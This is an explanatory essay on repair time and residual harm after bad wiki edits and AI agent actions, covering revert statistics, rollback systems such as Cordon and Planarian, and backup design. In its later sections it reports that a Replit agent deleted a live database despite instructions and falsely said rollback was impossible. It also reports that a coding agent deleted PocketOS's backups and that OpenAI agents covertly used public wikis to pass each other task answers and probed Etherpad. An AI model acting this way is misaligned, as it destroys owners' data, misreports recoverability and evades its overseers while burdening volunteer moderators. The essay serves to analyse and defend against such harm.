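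In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Run analysis of revert time and number changes over time for wikidata*, the analyst first omitted reverts that took more than 48 hours. A colleague suggested using the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times and so gives very long ones much less weight. If nine reverts take ten minutes each and a tenth takes 100 days, the ordinary mean is about ten days, but the geometric mean is 26 minutes. The geometric mean is useful for tracking typical revert times but hides most of the harm.

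Cobb's data show how much a time limit can change the results:

| Cases included | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired within 12 hours | 20 | 2 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Repaired within 48 hours | 21 | 2 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| All repaired cases | 23 | 4 minutes | 5.2 days |
| All cases, including the two still standing | 25 | 5 minutes | Unknown |

A 48-hour limit removes only two repairs but 98% of the total time. The median barely changes from row to row, which is why statisticians like it for skewed data and why it says so little about the worst cases. (The last row assumes that the two remaining cases had stood for more than five minutes.)

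Measured clean-up time also depends on when the measurement starts. *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer Production Systems* (2025), a study of 4,473 quality problems on Wikipedia, measures it from when someone detects the problem. This is a sensible way to study how editors organise repairs, but an error that goes unnoticed for a year and is then fixed within an hour of detection counts as taking one hour.

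Researchers can avoid much of this bias by starting from a list of errors that doesn't depend on Wikipedia's editors having found them. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, using scientific papers that journals had withdrawn because of errors, misconduct or other problems. They took the papers from Retraction Watch, a database of retractions, and found 1,181 citations of them on English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of these before the retraction and 20.1% after it without mentioning it. The remaining 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start.

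The citations that needed correcting stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues used survival analysis, which includes citations still uncorrected when the data end by counting them as having lasted at least that long.

They counted a citation as corrected only if editors removed it or put a visible warning in the article's text, so a notice in the reference list was not enough. A sentence can also be true even though the paper it cites was retracted. A looser standard would probably shorten the median time, but it seems unlikely to reduce it to minutes.

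By October 2024, articles that cited retracted papers without mentioning the retraction had received over 250 million views, according to a rougher count based on keywords. Many of those readers won't have reached the sentence citing the retracted paper.

The difference between four minutes and 3.68 years probably comes from how much an editor has to know to spot the problem. Anyone can see that an obscenity doesn't belong in an article, but a retracted paper looks like any other source until someone looks it up, and an editor who checked it when adding the citation has little reason to check again. Citations flagged by a program called RetractionBot tended to be corrected sooner. Citations of highly cited papers tended to take longer, perhaps because editors were reluctant to question them.

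### When ClueBot NG went down

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia* distinguishes four ways of stopping bad edits, according to their speed:

- Filters block some edits before anyone can save them.
- Programs revert others, often within seconds.
- Editors who watch recent changes revert more within seconds or minutes.
- Other editors come across what is left days later or, rarely, years later.

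The task was to measure how much each contributes on different wikis. In April 2025 its organisers assigned it to a researcher but moved it back to a list of research ideas within a week.

ClueBot NG, one of English Wikipedia's most active anti-vandalism bots, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as natural experiments in *When the Levee Breaks*. Nobody had chosen the dates to suit the study, so any change in how long bad edits took to be undone while the bot was down was probably due to its absence.

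The median time to revert bad edits almost doubled while Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG was down, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013). Bots made most of their reverts within a minute, and no other tool took over that early work during the outages. Editors reverted a smaller share of bad edits during the outages, but the share eventually reached about the usual level.

So Wikipedia relied on the bot for speed but had other ways of finding the same damage. This is fairly reassuring, given that the bot was one of its main checkers, but a wiki with few volunteers might have had nobody to take over after losing the bot.

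Even when ClueBot NG is working, it leaves much of the vandalism to people. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* says the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at a setting that limits mistaken reverts to 0.1% of good edits. An older setting caught about 55% but allowed mistaken reverts of up to 0.25%. If 500 of 10,000 edits are vandalism, the stricter setting catches 200 of them and wrongly reverts up to about 10 good edits, while the older one catches 275 and wrongly reverts up to about 24. The bot's operators chose to miss 75 more bad edits in order to spare about 14 good ones, presumably because a wrongful revert might drive a good editor away. They could do this because other editors were there to catch what the bot missed.

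The outages are weaker evidence about errors that both the bot and human editors find hard to see. While the bot was down, editors had to find crude vandalism, which they easily recognise. If the bot had kept running but missed a new kind of error, nobody would have had a reason to step in. Editors might have checked less carefully, assuming the bot had already checked the edits. A wiki that relies on one program to check agents' work is therefore more vulnerable to errors the program misses than to an outage.

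A doubled median is also a poor measure of how much extra harm the outages did. In Cobb's sample, fifteen of the repairs took less than ten minutes each. Doubling all fifteen times would add only 34 minutes to the 171,115 minutes that errors remained in total. Readers would have seen more obscenities, but that total would barely have changed unless the slowest repairs had also become slower.

### Errors that look right

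Hoaxes, which are articles written to deceive, are better evidence about convincing errors. In a 2016 study, Kumar, West and Leskovec measured how long hoaxes survived on Wikipedia after a volunteer had looked at the new article and let it through. According to *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), a survey of such research, other people identified 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that review, while about 1% lasted more than a year.

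*The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023), which also summarises the study, puts the share caught within the first day at 92%. It also reports that the longer a hoax had gone undetected, the more likely it was to stay undetected, as in Cobb's power law. Of every 1,000 hoaxes, about 80 would outlast the first day and 10 would last more than a year, so a hoax that survives its first day has about a one in eight chance of lasting a year.

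Wikipedia hoaxes that lasted at least a week had a median of 3 views a day, compared with 3.5 for similar genuine articles. About 1% of these hoaxes had at least 100 views a day. The sample included only hoaxes that Wikipedia's community had already found and listed, so the share of all hoaxes that last more than a year is probably higher.

A hoax is also easier to find than most false statements because it is a whole new article, and English Wikipedia's volunteers check new articles. A false sentence added to an old article doesn't go through that check. In Priedhorsky and colleagues' sample, 20% of the damage included misinformation, but the judges had trouble recognising misinformation. All three agreed in only 22% of the cases where at least one saw it, compared with 74% for spam.

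One example comes from an article on a Japanese social custom. Someone replaced "inside" with "house" as the English for *uchi*. The word can mean either, but only "inside" suits this custom. The editor probably meant well, and a reader would need a good knowledge of Japanese to notice the mistake.

Text from language models can contain errors of this kind in almost every sentence. Wiki Education, a nonprofit whose courses bring in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, described its experience in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. In 2025 its staff ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178, none from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles against their sources.

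They had expected invented sources but found them in only 7% of the articles. More than two-thirds had a less visible fault, in which a plausible sentence cited a real and relevant source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Such a sentence may be true, but a reader can't confirm it from the cited source.

An editor who clicks on such a citation finds a real publication on the right subject, and has to read it to find the fault. Most of the edits that Wiki Education later reverted "seemed acceptable with a cursory review". Staff also proposed deleting some articles that they thought were beyond repair, but other Wikipedia editors removed several of those proposals. An error that one editor finds may therefore stay in place if others can't see it or don't agree that it is serious.

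Wiki Education gives no revert times. Some of the flagged articles may have stood for more than two years before the review, since the search went back to 2022. In the second half of 2025, staff checked new edits with Pangram almost as soon as participants made them. Pangram raised 314 alerts about live articles, and staff, instructors, other Wikipedia editors and sometimes the participants themselves reverted the text. About 5% of participants triggered such an alert, while staff had expected 25% based on the earlier trend. Staff credit early warnings and training for the lower rate, though they had no comparison group.

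The improvement shows that repair time depends heavily on whether anyone is looking for a particular kind of error. But it also makes Wiki Education dependent on a single detector, Pangram, as Wikipedia was on ClueBot NG for its fastest reverts. Researchers at two universities and Wiki Education's chief technology officer, who had chosen the detector, ran Pangram on student edits made between 2015 and ChatGPT's release. It correctly classified all of them as human-written, which is strong evidence that it rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing, at least in ordinary prose (it was less reliable on bibliographies and outlines). The test did not measure how much AI-written text Pangram misses, and neither did Wiki Education's staff, who checked only the articles it had flagged.

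### From vandals to agents

Vandalism gets reverted quickly because it is easy to recognise. Cobb classed 84% of the cases in the 2009 sample as adolescent fooling around, and only about 8% as attempts to leave a nearly invisible mark, such as a slightly misspelled name. Much vandalism also comes from new or anonymous accounts, which patrollers watch closely. A well-meaning agent's bad edits are likely to be mostly hard to spot, because it writes clean prose and cites sources. After a few thousand acceptable edits, its account also has a better record than most people's.

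The four-minute median is therefore a fair guide to how soon editors on a busy wiki would notice an agent that blanked pages or broke their formatting, but a poor guide to how soon they would notice unsupported claims. Retracted papers and hoaxes are closer comparisons, but a citation of a retracted paper may have been sound when an editor added it, and someone writing a hoax, unlike an agent making a mistake, is trying to avoid detection. Wiki Education's articles contain the kind of error an agent might make, but people pasted in the text from the chatbots of 2022 to 2025. Newer models may make fewer such errors, and the ones they still make may be harder to spot.

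None of these studies measured how quickly an AI agent's edits were reverted. Volunteers flagged TomWikiAssist's writing within days of its account's first edits, but that was one agent, which wrote new articles and said it was an AI when an editor asked.

An operator could measure how long bad edits last by having someone check a random sample of an agent's edits against their sources and record how long each bad one stood, including those still on the page. Suppose a check of 200 edits, 90 days after they were made, finds 10 bad ones. Editors had reverted four within five minutes, and nobody had noticed the other six. The median time to revert would be under five minutes, because it counts only the four reverted edits, but the median time that a bad edit stood would be at least 90 days.

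## What remains after an action has been undone

In the earlier comparison, residual harm (L) was zero. If L exceeds about 73 reviewer-minutes and the other values stay the same, approval is worthwhile even if someone repairs every bad action instantly.

Suppose an agent changes the maximum daily dose in a wiki article about a medicine from 40 mg to 400 mg at 10:00, and an editor reverts the change at 10:40. In those forty minutes:

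- A nursing student copies the wrong dose into a handout.
- Another website, which republishes the wiki's articles and refreshes them once a month, takes a new copy.
- An editor updates a table of doses in a different article to match.
- The wiki emails the text of the change to people who follow the article.

The revert changes none of this. The student has to learn of the mistake, the other website has to refresh its copy early, and someone has to send the followers a correction. The table may be the hardest to find, because the first article's history contains no link to it, although it is the easiest to fix. A later editor who trusts the table could put the wrong dose back into the first article.

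### Edits that Wikipedia removes from its history

A revert leaves the bad version in the page's history, which is a problem if the text is libelous or includes someone's home address. English Wikipedia's software therefore lets some users hide an edit's text, its summary or its author's name. About 40 users had this tool from January 2009, and about 1,800 administrators received it in May 2010. Ordinary vandalism doesn't qualify for hiding. For the worst cases, mainly defamation and private information, a stronger version called suppression hides the edit even from administrators and leaves no entry in the public log.

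*What Wikipedia Deletes* (West and Lee, 2011) covers a year of Wikipedia's deletion log, starting in January 2010, and reports 49,161 hidden edits, grouped into 18,907 incidents.

| Reason given | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grossly insulting or offensive | 11,021 | 58% |
| Purely disruptive | 3,853 | 20% |
| Copyright violation | 2,146 | 11% |
| Other or unclear | 1,887 | 10% |

The log doesn't contain the hidden text, but West and Lee had saved about four million edits as people made them in August 2010, so they could read some of what administrators later hid. Almost all the offensive edits attacked a particular person, often with sexual claims or racial slurs. West and Lee also identified more than 100 suppressed edits, which most often published people's addresses and phone numbers.

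West and Lee's archive shows how easily a copy can outlast a deletion. They collected it for research and published none of the hidden text, but anyone could have used the same public channels, and Wikipedia's administrators can't delete copies stored on other people's computers.

| Median | All incidents | Copyright violations |
|---|---|---|
| Time as the current version of the page | About 2 minutes | 21 days |
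| Time until an administrator hid it (incidents after May 2010) | 2 hours | 21.6 days |
| Views while it was the current version | 1.25 | 36 |

By the usual measure, editors dealt with the typical incident in two minutes, but anyone could still read the text in the page's history for about two hours. Copyright violations lasted far longer, probably because copied text looks like any other competent paragraph. The same would be true of a paragraph that an agent copied from a newspaper.

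Readers saw content that was later hidden about 5.9 million times in 2010, or in 0.007% of page views. The 18,907 incidents averaged at least 310 views each. The median incident had only about one, but a single view of a home address is enough to do harm if the reader is a stalker. The true exposure was higher, since the log includes only what someone caught. Administrators were also still working through old cases, and only 42% of the incidents they handled in 2010 had begun that year.

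Hiding an edit can also affect people who did nothing wrong. If someone pastes in a copyrighted passage and other editors then improve the rest of the article, every later version contains the passage, so an administrator has to hide them all. Most incidents involved a single edit, but copyright incidents involved an average of 12.5.

### How reverts affect the people reverted

Reverting an edit can itself do harm by discouraging the person who made it. *Don't Bite the Newbies* (Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl, 2011) compared 200,000 Wikipedia edits that someone else had reverted with 200,000 that nobody had. Each edit came from a different registered editor, and apparent vandalism was excluded. The study compared each editor's activity in the week before the edit with the four weeks after it.

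In the first of those weeks, editors who had not been reverted became more active, by about 0.3 standard deviations, while reverted editors became less active, by about 0.1. Reverted editors were also less likely to be editing eight weeks later. Those who had been on Wikipedia for over a year returned to the activity level of their unreverted peers within two weeks, while those who had joined in the past month took more than four. Reverts by experienced editors discouraged people more than reverts by newcomers did.

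The editors who stayed did better work, and their chance of having another edit reverted fell by about 4 percentage points, from roughly 11%. Some of that drop came from caution, since they also began making smaller changes. But Halfaker and colleagues also measured productivity by how many words an editor added and how many later versions of the article those words survived. Reverted editors gained more on this measure, on average, than unreverted ones, even with those who quit included. Editors who were already very productive gained less.

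The study is observational, so part of the difference may come from who gets reverted. Experienced editors, for example, might be better at spotting contributors who would have left anyway. Still, it is decent evidence that people can learn from being reverted and that newcomers suffer the most from it.

Reverting an agent's edit won't offend the agent, but it might offend people who edited the page afterwards. Suppose an agent adds an invented statistic, a newcomer rewrites the same paragraph to make it clearer, and a volunteer then restores the version from before the agent's edit. This also removes the newcomer's work, and the newcomer, who made no mistake, learns nothing from it. Halfaker and colleagues didn't study such cases separately, but a revert like this seems likely to discourage people at least as much as a deserved one.

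### Rollbacks, outboxes and sagas

Database engineers dealt with residual effects long before AI agents existed. When a bank's software moves money between two accounts, the database treats the withdrawal and the deposit as one transaction. If the deposit fails, the database rolls the withdrawal back, and normally no other user has seen the half-finished state. The rollback leaves no residual harm because nothing has left the database.

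If software emails a customer halfway through a transaction, rolling back the transaction can't recall the email. A common solution is to hold outgoing messages in an outbox until the transaction has succeeded. If the transaction fails, the software deletes them.

Some tasks can't wait in this way. A long transaction may hold on to records that other people need, and an airline won't keep a seat open for hours while a customer's software decides whether to buy it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, each of which takes effect immediately. They called the series a saga. Either every step succeeds, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the steps that did. If the fourth step of a saga fails, the full sequence is:

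T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

Here T₁ is the first step and C₁ the action that compensates for it.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to language-model agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with separate agents to book the flights, hotels and train. The system records each booking, how to cancel it, and which other bookings depend on it. If no hotel in Cologne has a room, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight, then plans again.

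Cancelling can cost money even when the saga works as designed. If the train ticket was $80 and non-refundable, the hotel cancels for free, and the airline keeps $200, the traveller ends up with no trip and $280 less. Because each step takes effect immediately, another customer may also have found the flight full and paid more for a different one, and the first traveller's cancellation won't refund that customer.

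Chang and Geng's dinner-planning test, from March 2025, examined whether a plan stayed consistent when it had to change. A family had to collect relatives from the airport and cook Thanksgiving dinner, but one flight was three hours late. When Claude 3.7 replanned on its own, it left the oven unattended and moved dinner past the deadline. GPT-o1 kept to every constraint it was given but added half an hour of traffic that wasn't in the problem. SagaLLM returns everyone to their last saved position and reschedules from there, with separate agents checking the constraints. Today's models may no longer make Claude 3.7's mistakes, and it is much easier to reset people's positions in a plan than to bring back people who have actually left for the airport.

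### What Cordon and Planarian restore

Restoring an agent's own state, such as its memory and working files, does not restore the state of the world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run in a simulated company where an agent was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier point would let it start again, but its account would still have the wrong name and the other colleague would still have the message.

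In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to contain such effects. The agent works on a shadow copy of the user's files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task ends, software examines everything together and either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards them all.

Examining an agent's steps together can expose problems that no single step would. For example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and drafts a message to its team. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon tracks which earlier results each result came from, so it can stop the message even if the key's exact text no longer appears.

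Chen and colleagues ran 45 workflows, each designed to cause some harm, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent caused the harm every time. Versions of existing defences prevented it in 14 cases, missed it in 26, and detected it too late in 5, while Cordon prevented it in all 45. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers designed the workflows around the risks that Cordon addresses and tested only one existing defence in each case, rather than several together.

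They also tested how well Cordon cleans up after a failed step, compared with Git, the version-control program that most programmers use.

| Method | Median time to undo | Differences left over (median) | Work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 milliseconds | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 milliseconds | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 22 milliseconds | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Even on one computer, an undo can be less complete than it looks. Git restores only the files it tracks, so it left behind untracked files that the agent had created. Adding a clean-up command removed those files, but the work still couldn't resume if the agent had changed a file's permissions.

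On ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. On the risky workflows, when a person approved every flagged action, tasks took 23% longer on average, including the wait. But an outbox is of little use when the agent needs an answer to continue. An agent asking a supplier for a price, for example, has to send the message before it can do the rest of the work. Chen and colleagues accept that a sent message cannot be recalled, so at that point Cordon only keeps a record to help people deal with the consequences.

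*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent's changes to outside services take effect at once and prepares to reverse them. The software takes snapshots of the agent's files and running programs. When the agent changes a database, the software first saves the old values of the affected rows, and it notes which rows are new. To roll back, it undoes the changes in reverse order, restoring the old values and deleting the new rows. It refuses any request it can't reverse. Among outside services, the prototype supports only databases that use the query language SQL.

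Snapshots and rollbacks added 3% to the time agents took on 50 database tasks. Agents that could return to earlier points also scored 15 times as high in a Mario game, but that result doesn't cover cases where customers have acted on an agent's first attempt before it is undone.

Guo and colleagues guarantee consistency only if nobody else is changing the same data, so their guarantee doesn't cover most shared resources. Suppose an agent raises a product's price from $10 to $12, and a colleague then sets it to $15 because the supplier's costs have gone up. If the agent's user rolls back the agent's change, the software replaces the colleague's $15 with $10. The software could first check whether the price is still $12, but if it isn't, a person has to decide what to do, as when Wikipedia's undo link fails. Neither approach compensates customers who already paid $12.

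Agents that manage cloud services have a similar safeguard. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on such services, likens one property of STRATUS, a 2025 agent system, to a rollback mechanism. The property, transactional no-regression, means roughly that an attempted repair shouldn't leave the service worse than before. It doesn't cover the effect on a customer whose order failed during the attempt.

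### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause new harm, even when the restoration works perfectly, if the agent then repeats something it has already done. Say a company saves its agent's state at 10:00. At 10:01 the agent pays a supplier $4,000, and at 10:02 it crashes. The company restores it to the state from 10:00, in which it hasn't yet paid the supplier, so it pays again and the company loses $4,000.

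Conventional software avoids this with an idempotency key, a label attached to each request. If a payment service receives two requests with the same key, it carries out only one. A conventional program sends the same request with the same key each time, but Wang and colleagues point out that a restored agent writes its request afresh. It might write "Invoice 118, March" the first time and "March invoice (no. 118)" the second. If the software derives the key from the wording, the keys differ and the service treats the second request as new. Deriving the key from the invoice number would prevent this if the agent always gets the number right.

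Even an agent that never crashes can make this mistake. If a service carries out a payment but its reply gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. Wang and colleagues summarise two 2026 benchmarks on this problem. In LIMBO, leading models repeated a request that was still in progress, or that had reached them twice, in 56% to 74% of episodes. Putting an idempotency key on every request cut the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost reply duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

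A safer design keeps a list of everything that has left the system and stores it outside the saved state, so that restoring the agent doesn't erase it. When the restored agent tries to pay the supplier again, the software finds the earlier payment and returns its result without sending another. If the list is unclear, the agent has to check with the payment service before doing anything else. Planarian partly addresses the problem by leaving the agent's memory unchanged during a rollback, so the agent still has a record of what it tried.

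Restoring an agent also doesn't correct the cause of its error. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents and judge whether returning the agents to the moment before the first error would have been enough. Claude judged that this would have worked in 35 runs, but that in 56 the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would probably have failed again. No person checked a sample of these judgments. Hardly any of the runs touched an outside system, so the figures concern faulty reasoning more than lasting damage.

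### Replit, PocketOS and the Philadelphia police

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools. Lemkin reported that, despite instructions to change nothing, the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent said that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate live databases from the ones used for development.

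The data survived, so the lasting harm was mostly lost time and trust. The harm could have been worse if Lemkin had believed the agent and started rebuilding the database by hand. An agent's claim about what can be recovered comes from the same model that made the mistake, so someone should test it before giving up on the data.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, nearly lost three months of data in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so deleting the volume removed both. PocketOS's newest other copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, but PocketOS could not have done so by itself.

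In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and no backup would have helped. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Fortune and The Business Times then reported on the false tip that October. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the tip was marked as spam.

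Restoring Anthropic's own test system would not have removed the tip from the police's system. The only remedy was a compensating action, telling the police that the tip was false. Anthropic could not do that until someone there noticed the tip, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If a detective had taken the tip seriously, a warning the same day might have prevented nearly all the wasted work, but after two months the detective might already have questioned an innocent person.

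### Deleting the means of recovery

If a sound backup exists, a company's staff know how to restore a large database, though doing so may take days and a good deal of money. Deleting the backup may do no harm at first, but it leaves the staff unable to undo any later mistake.

| Action | What happens at once | What people can do about a later mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the live database, with backups stored elsewhere | Service stops | Restore the last backup and re-enter newer records |
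| Deleting the backups | Nothing visible | Nothing, if the live database is lost |
| Erasing the list of payments already sent | Nothing visible | Ask each bank before trying any payment again |
| Removing every other administrator's access | Little, until someone needs it | Wait for the hosting company to restore access |

Patil and colleagues recommend in GoEX that actions be judged by their results. This works badly for the last three, because the results look fine at first. Rating each action's reversibility in advance can also fail. Suppose a developer rates deleting the database as reversible because there are nightly backups, and deleting old backups as low-risk because the database is still there. Each rating is reasonable on its own. But if an agent deletes the backups on Monday and the database on Tuesday, it has followed both ratings and the company can't recover its data. Deleting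 the database should have been re-rated as irreversible once the backups were gone.

Deleting the backups increases the loss that each later decision can cause (ρ in Christiano's low-stakes argument). This includes decisions by other agents and by people who don't know the backups are gone.

The expected cost of an agent deleting a company's database depends heavily on whether the same mistake can also delete the backup. Suppose the chance of deletion is 1 in 1,000 each year, restoring the database from a backup would cost $5,000, and losing it for good would cost $2 million. The expected cost is then $5 a year if the backup always survives, and $2,000 a year if it is always deleted too.

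| Where the backups are | Chance that the same mistake deletes them too | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| In the same account as the database | 50% | About $1,000 |
| In an account the agent can't open | 1% | About $25 |

The agent is equally error-prone in both rows, but moving the backups cuts the expected loss by a factor of about 40. A person could instead approve every deletion, but they would have to know when a request covered the backups as well as the database.

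A hosting company can also delay permanent deletion. For example, it could hide a deleted volume immediately but keep it recoverable for a week, so the customer has time to notice a mistake. The delay has to apply whether a person or software requests the deletion, and an agent should not be able to cancel it with the credentials it uses. This works well for backups, since a legitimate deletion rarely needs to be permanent the same day. It is a poor fit for volumes that contain private information, such as someone's home address, because somebody might copy the information while it is still recoverable, and each extra day adds to that risk.

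## Whether repair can keep pace with agents

A wiki's volunteers can revert one bad edit in seconds, but if thousands of other edits are ahead of it in the queue, it may wait for weeks. The earlier comparison left out the effect of such a backlog because it assumed that the harm from one action doesn't depend on the agent's other actions.

Say that bad edits arrive at a rate of a per day and reviewers can undo m per day. If a is larger than m, the backlog grows by a − m every day. After t days it holds (a − m)t edits. If reviewers take the oldest first, the number of days that a new bad edit waits is:

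(a − m)t / m

The backlog and the wait both keep growing for as long as the agent runs, so the time to revert has no upper limit.

At half a minute each, 13,000 bad edits would take one person about 108 hours to undo. A volunteer with two free hours every evening would need about 54 evenings. Keeping up with 13,000 bad edits in one week would take the same person more than fifteen hours a day.

Waits for repair lengthen before reviewers reach their limit, because bad edits come in bursts. In the simplest queue model, where arrivals and repair times vary at random, the average time until repair is 1/(m − a) days, where m is the number of edits reviewers can undo per day and a is the number of bad edits that arrive per day. If reviewers can undo 100 edits a day, a bad edit stays in place for about half an hour on average when 50 arrive per day, 2.4 hours when 90 arrive, and a full day when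 99 arrive.

Reviewers also have to find the bad edits. In the cost comparison, checking an edit takes two minutes, repairing a bad one takes one minute, and 5% of edits are bad. At those values, an agent that makes 1,000 edits a day creates about 34 hours of work a day. Repairs take only 50 minutes of that, so a faster undo button would save little time. A volunteer with half an hour a day could check and repair about 15 of the agent's edits. A bot working at Wikipedia's usual limit of twenty edits a minute would make that many in 45 seconds.

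### What happened to DseWiki

Helmut Leitner runs DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, from Graz, Austria (Cornelißen, 2026, *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*). Its users had written 2,640 pages since 2001, but it had become nearly dormant by 2026. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing began using it to pass each other answers to timed research tasks.

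The dates below come mainly from Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). The clean-up dates come from Business Today (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and starts deleting them |
| 16 June | The busiest week begins, with about 13,000 edits |
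| 22 June | The edits stop |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits |
| Late July | The moderator finishes the clean-up |
| 4 September | Reuters reports the incident, and Leitner closes the wiki to open editing |

News reports give different totals because they count different things. Cornelißen traces the figure of about 18,000 to the researchers who uncovered the incident and counted posts on six wikis. Reuters' figure of more than 15,000 covers DseWiki alone. The researchers' published data contain 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki, so the data are probably incomplete.

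The moderator deleted pages one at a time, every evening for six weeks. On the worst days in June, agents created about 400 pages a day and the moderator deleted about 100. At those rates the backlog grows by 300 pages a day and reaches 1,500 after five days, so a page created on the fifth day waits about fifteen days for deletion. Agents also replaced the wiki's front page with lists of links nine times, and someone restored it each time. The agents kept some of their material available after the moderator had deleted it.

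Business Today reported that the clean-up took tens of hours, which is plausible. Agents created roughly 4,600 pages, and deleting them at half a minute each would take 38 hours. Making 13,000 separate reverts would take 108 hours, but deleting a page removes every edit to it at once.

The agents were not especially fast. Their 13,000 edits in the busiest week average about 1.3 a minute, though some hours were surely busier. An approved Wikipedia bot working at the usual limit would have made as many in under eleven hours, and Addbot made about five a minute for nearly three weeks without major objections. DseWiki's main problem was having so few people to review edits. It also had to remove nearly everything the agents posted, whereas Wikipedia could keep Addbot's edits.

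The German wiki's moderator noticed the agents' posts within nine days of the first ones, about as soon as anyone could expect on a site that hardly anyone visited. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* wrongly states that nobody noticed until late August. Outside researchers found out later who was probably behind the posts. Early detection achieved little because one person couldn't delete pages quickly enough and had no way to stop the agents at their source.

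*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the edits ended abruptly after people or systems connected with OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers believe that OpenAI stopped the edits. The evidence is circumstantial, but if they are right, the company could have offered to help with the clean-up, which went on for another five weeks.

When Reuters asked about the incident, OpenAI said it was "unable to meaningfully respond to claims on a report we have not reviewed" and disputed that the agents' actions amounted to hacking. It later confirmed what it called the "wiki incident" and described it as misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to do what people intended. It considered the incident similar to cases it had already disclosed. OpenAI also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish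 its own framework within weeks. NDTV quotes the company as saying it was "past time" for clear standards.

Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that legal advisers were among those who had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from the company but would not say when. Such a report may lead to better rules, but it doesn't help moderators who are still deleting pages.

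DseWiki had let anyone edit for 25 years. Since 4 September, editors have needed a password from Leitner, who gives the agents' activity as the reason in a notice on the front page. The wiki has moved from act-then-revert to the broadest kind of approve-first, in which Leitner decides who may edit at all. This will keep out most unwanted agents, but a programmer who spots a wrong line of code now has to write to Leitner before correcting it. The moderator has deleted the agents' pages, but the password requirement remains.

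Agents may have been active on other small sites too. Volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites by mid-September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, though nobody had independently confirmed much of it or linked most of the new sites to a particular company. Most of the sites had only a handful of posts. One was a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). Undoing 30 edits takes about 15 minutes, but a teacher who doesn't expect agents to edit the wiki has no reason to check for changes, and school may be out for the summer.

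### The cost of finding a few edits

The Wikimedia Foundation has far more staff and volunteers than DseWiki, but it still found it hard to search for agents' edits. It began looking only after reports that OpenAI's agents had misused other sites, and it published its findings on 5 October 2026. The traffic it attributed to the agents dated back to at least May.

Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's statement at length. The foundation believes that OpenAI operated the agents. As with TomWikiAssist, nobody had sought approval for any of the edits. Nearly all were sandbox tests, but the foundation called the few changes to a citation tool "potentially malicious".

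Agents also tried and failed to break into Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. The foundation found no sign that they had compromised its systems or data, or had used its sites to coordinate with each other.

Reverting these edits would have been quick, but the foundation was more worried by "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". An investigator has to find a few edits among the enormous number made by people and ordinary bots, then work out who ran the accounts. This is expensive even for a company searching its own records. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended actions by its agents. A volunteer-run wiki doesn't have that much money or access to those records.

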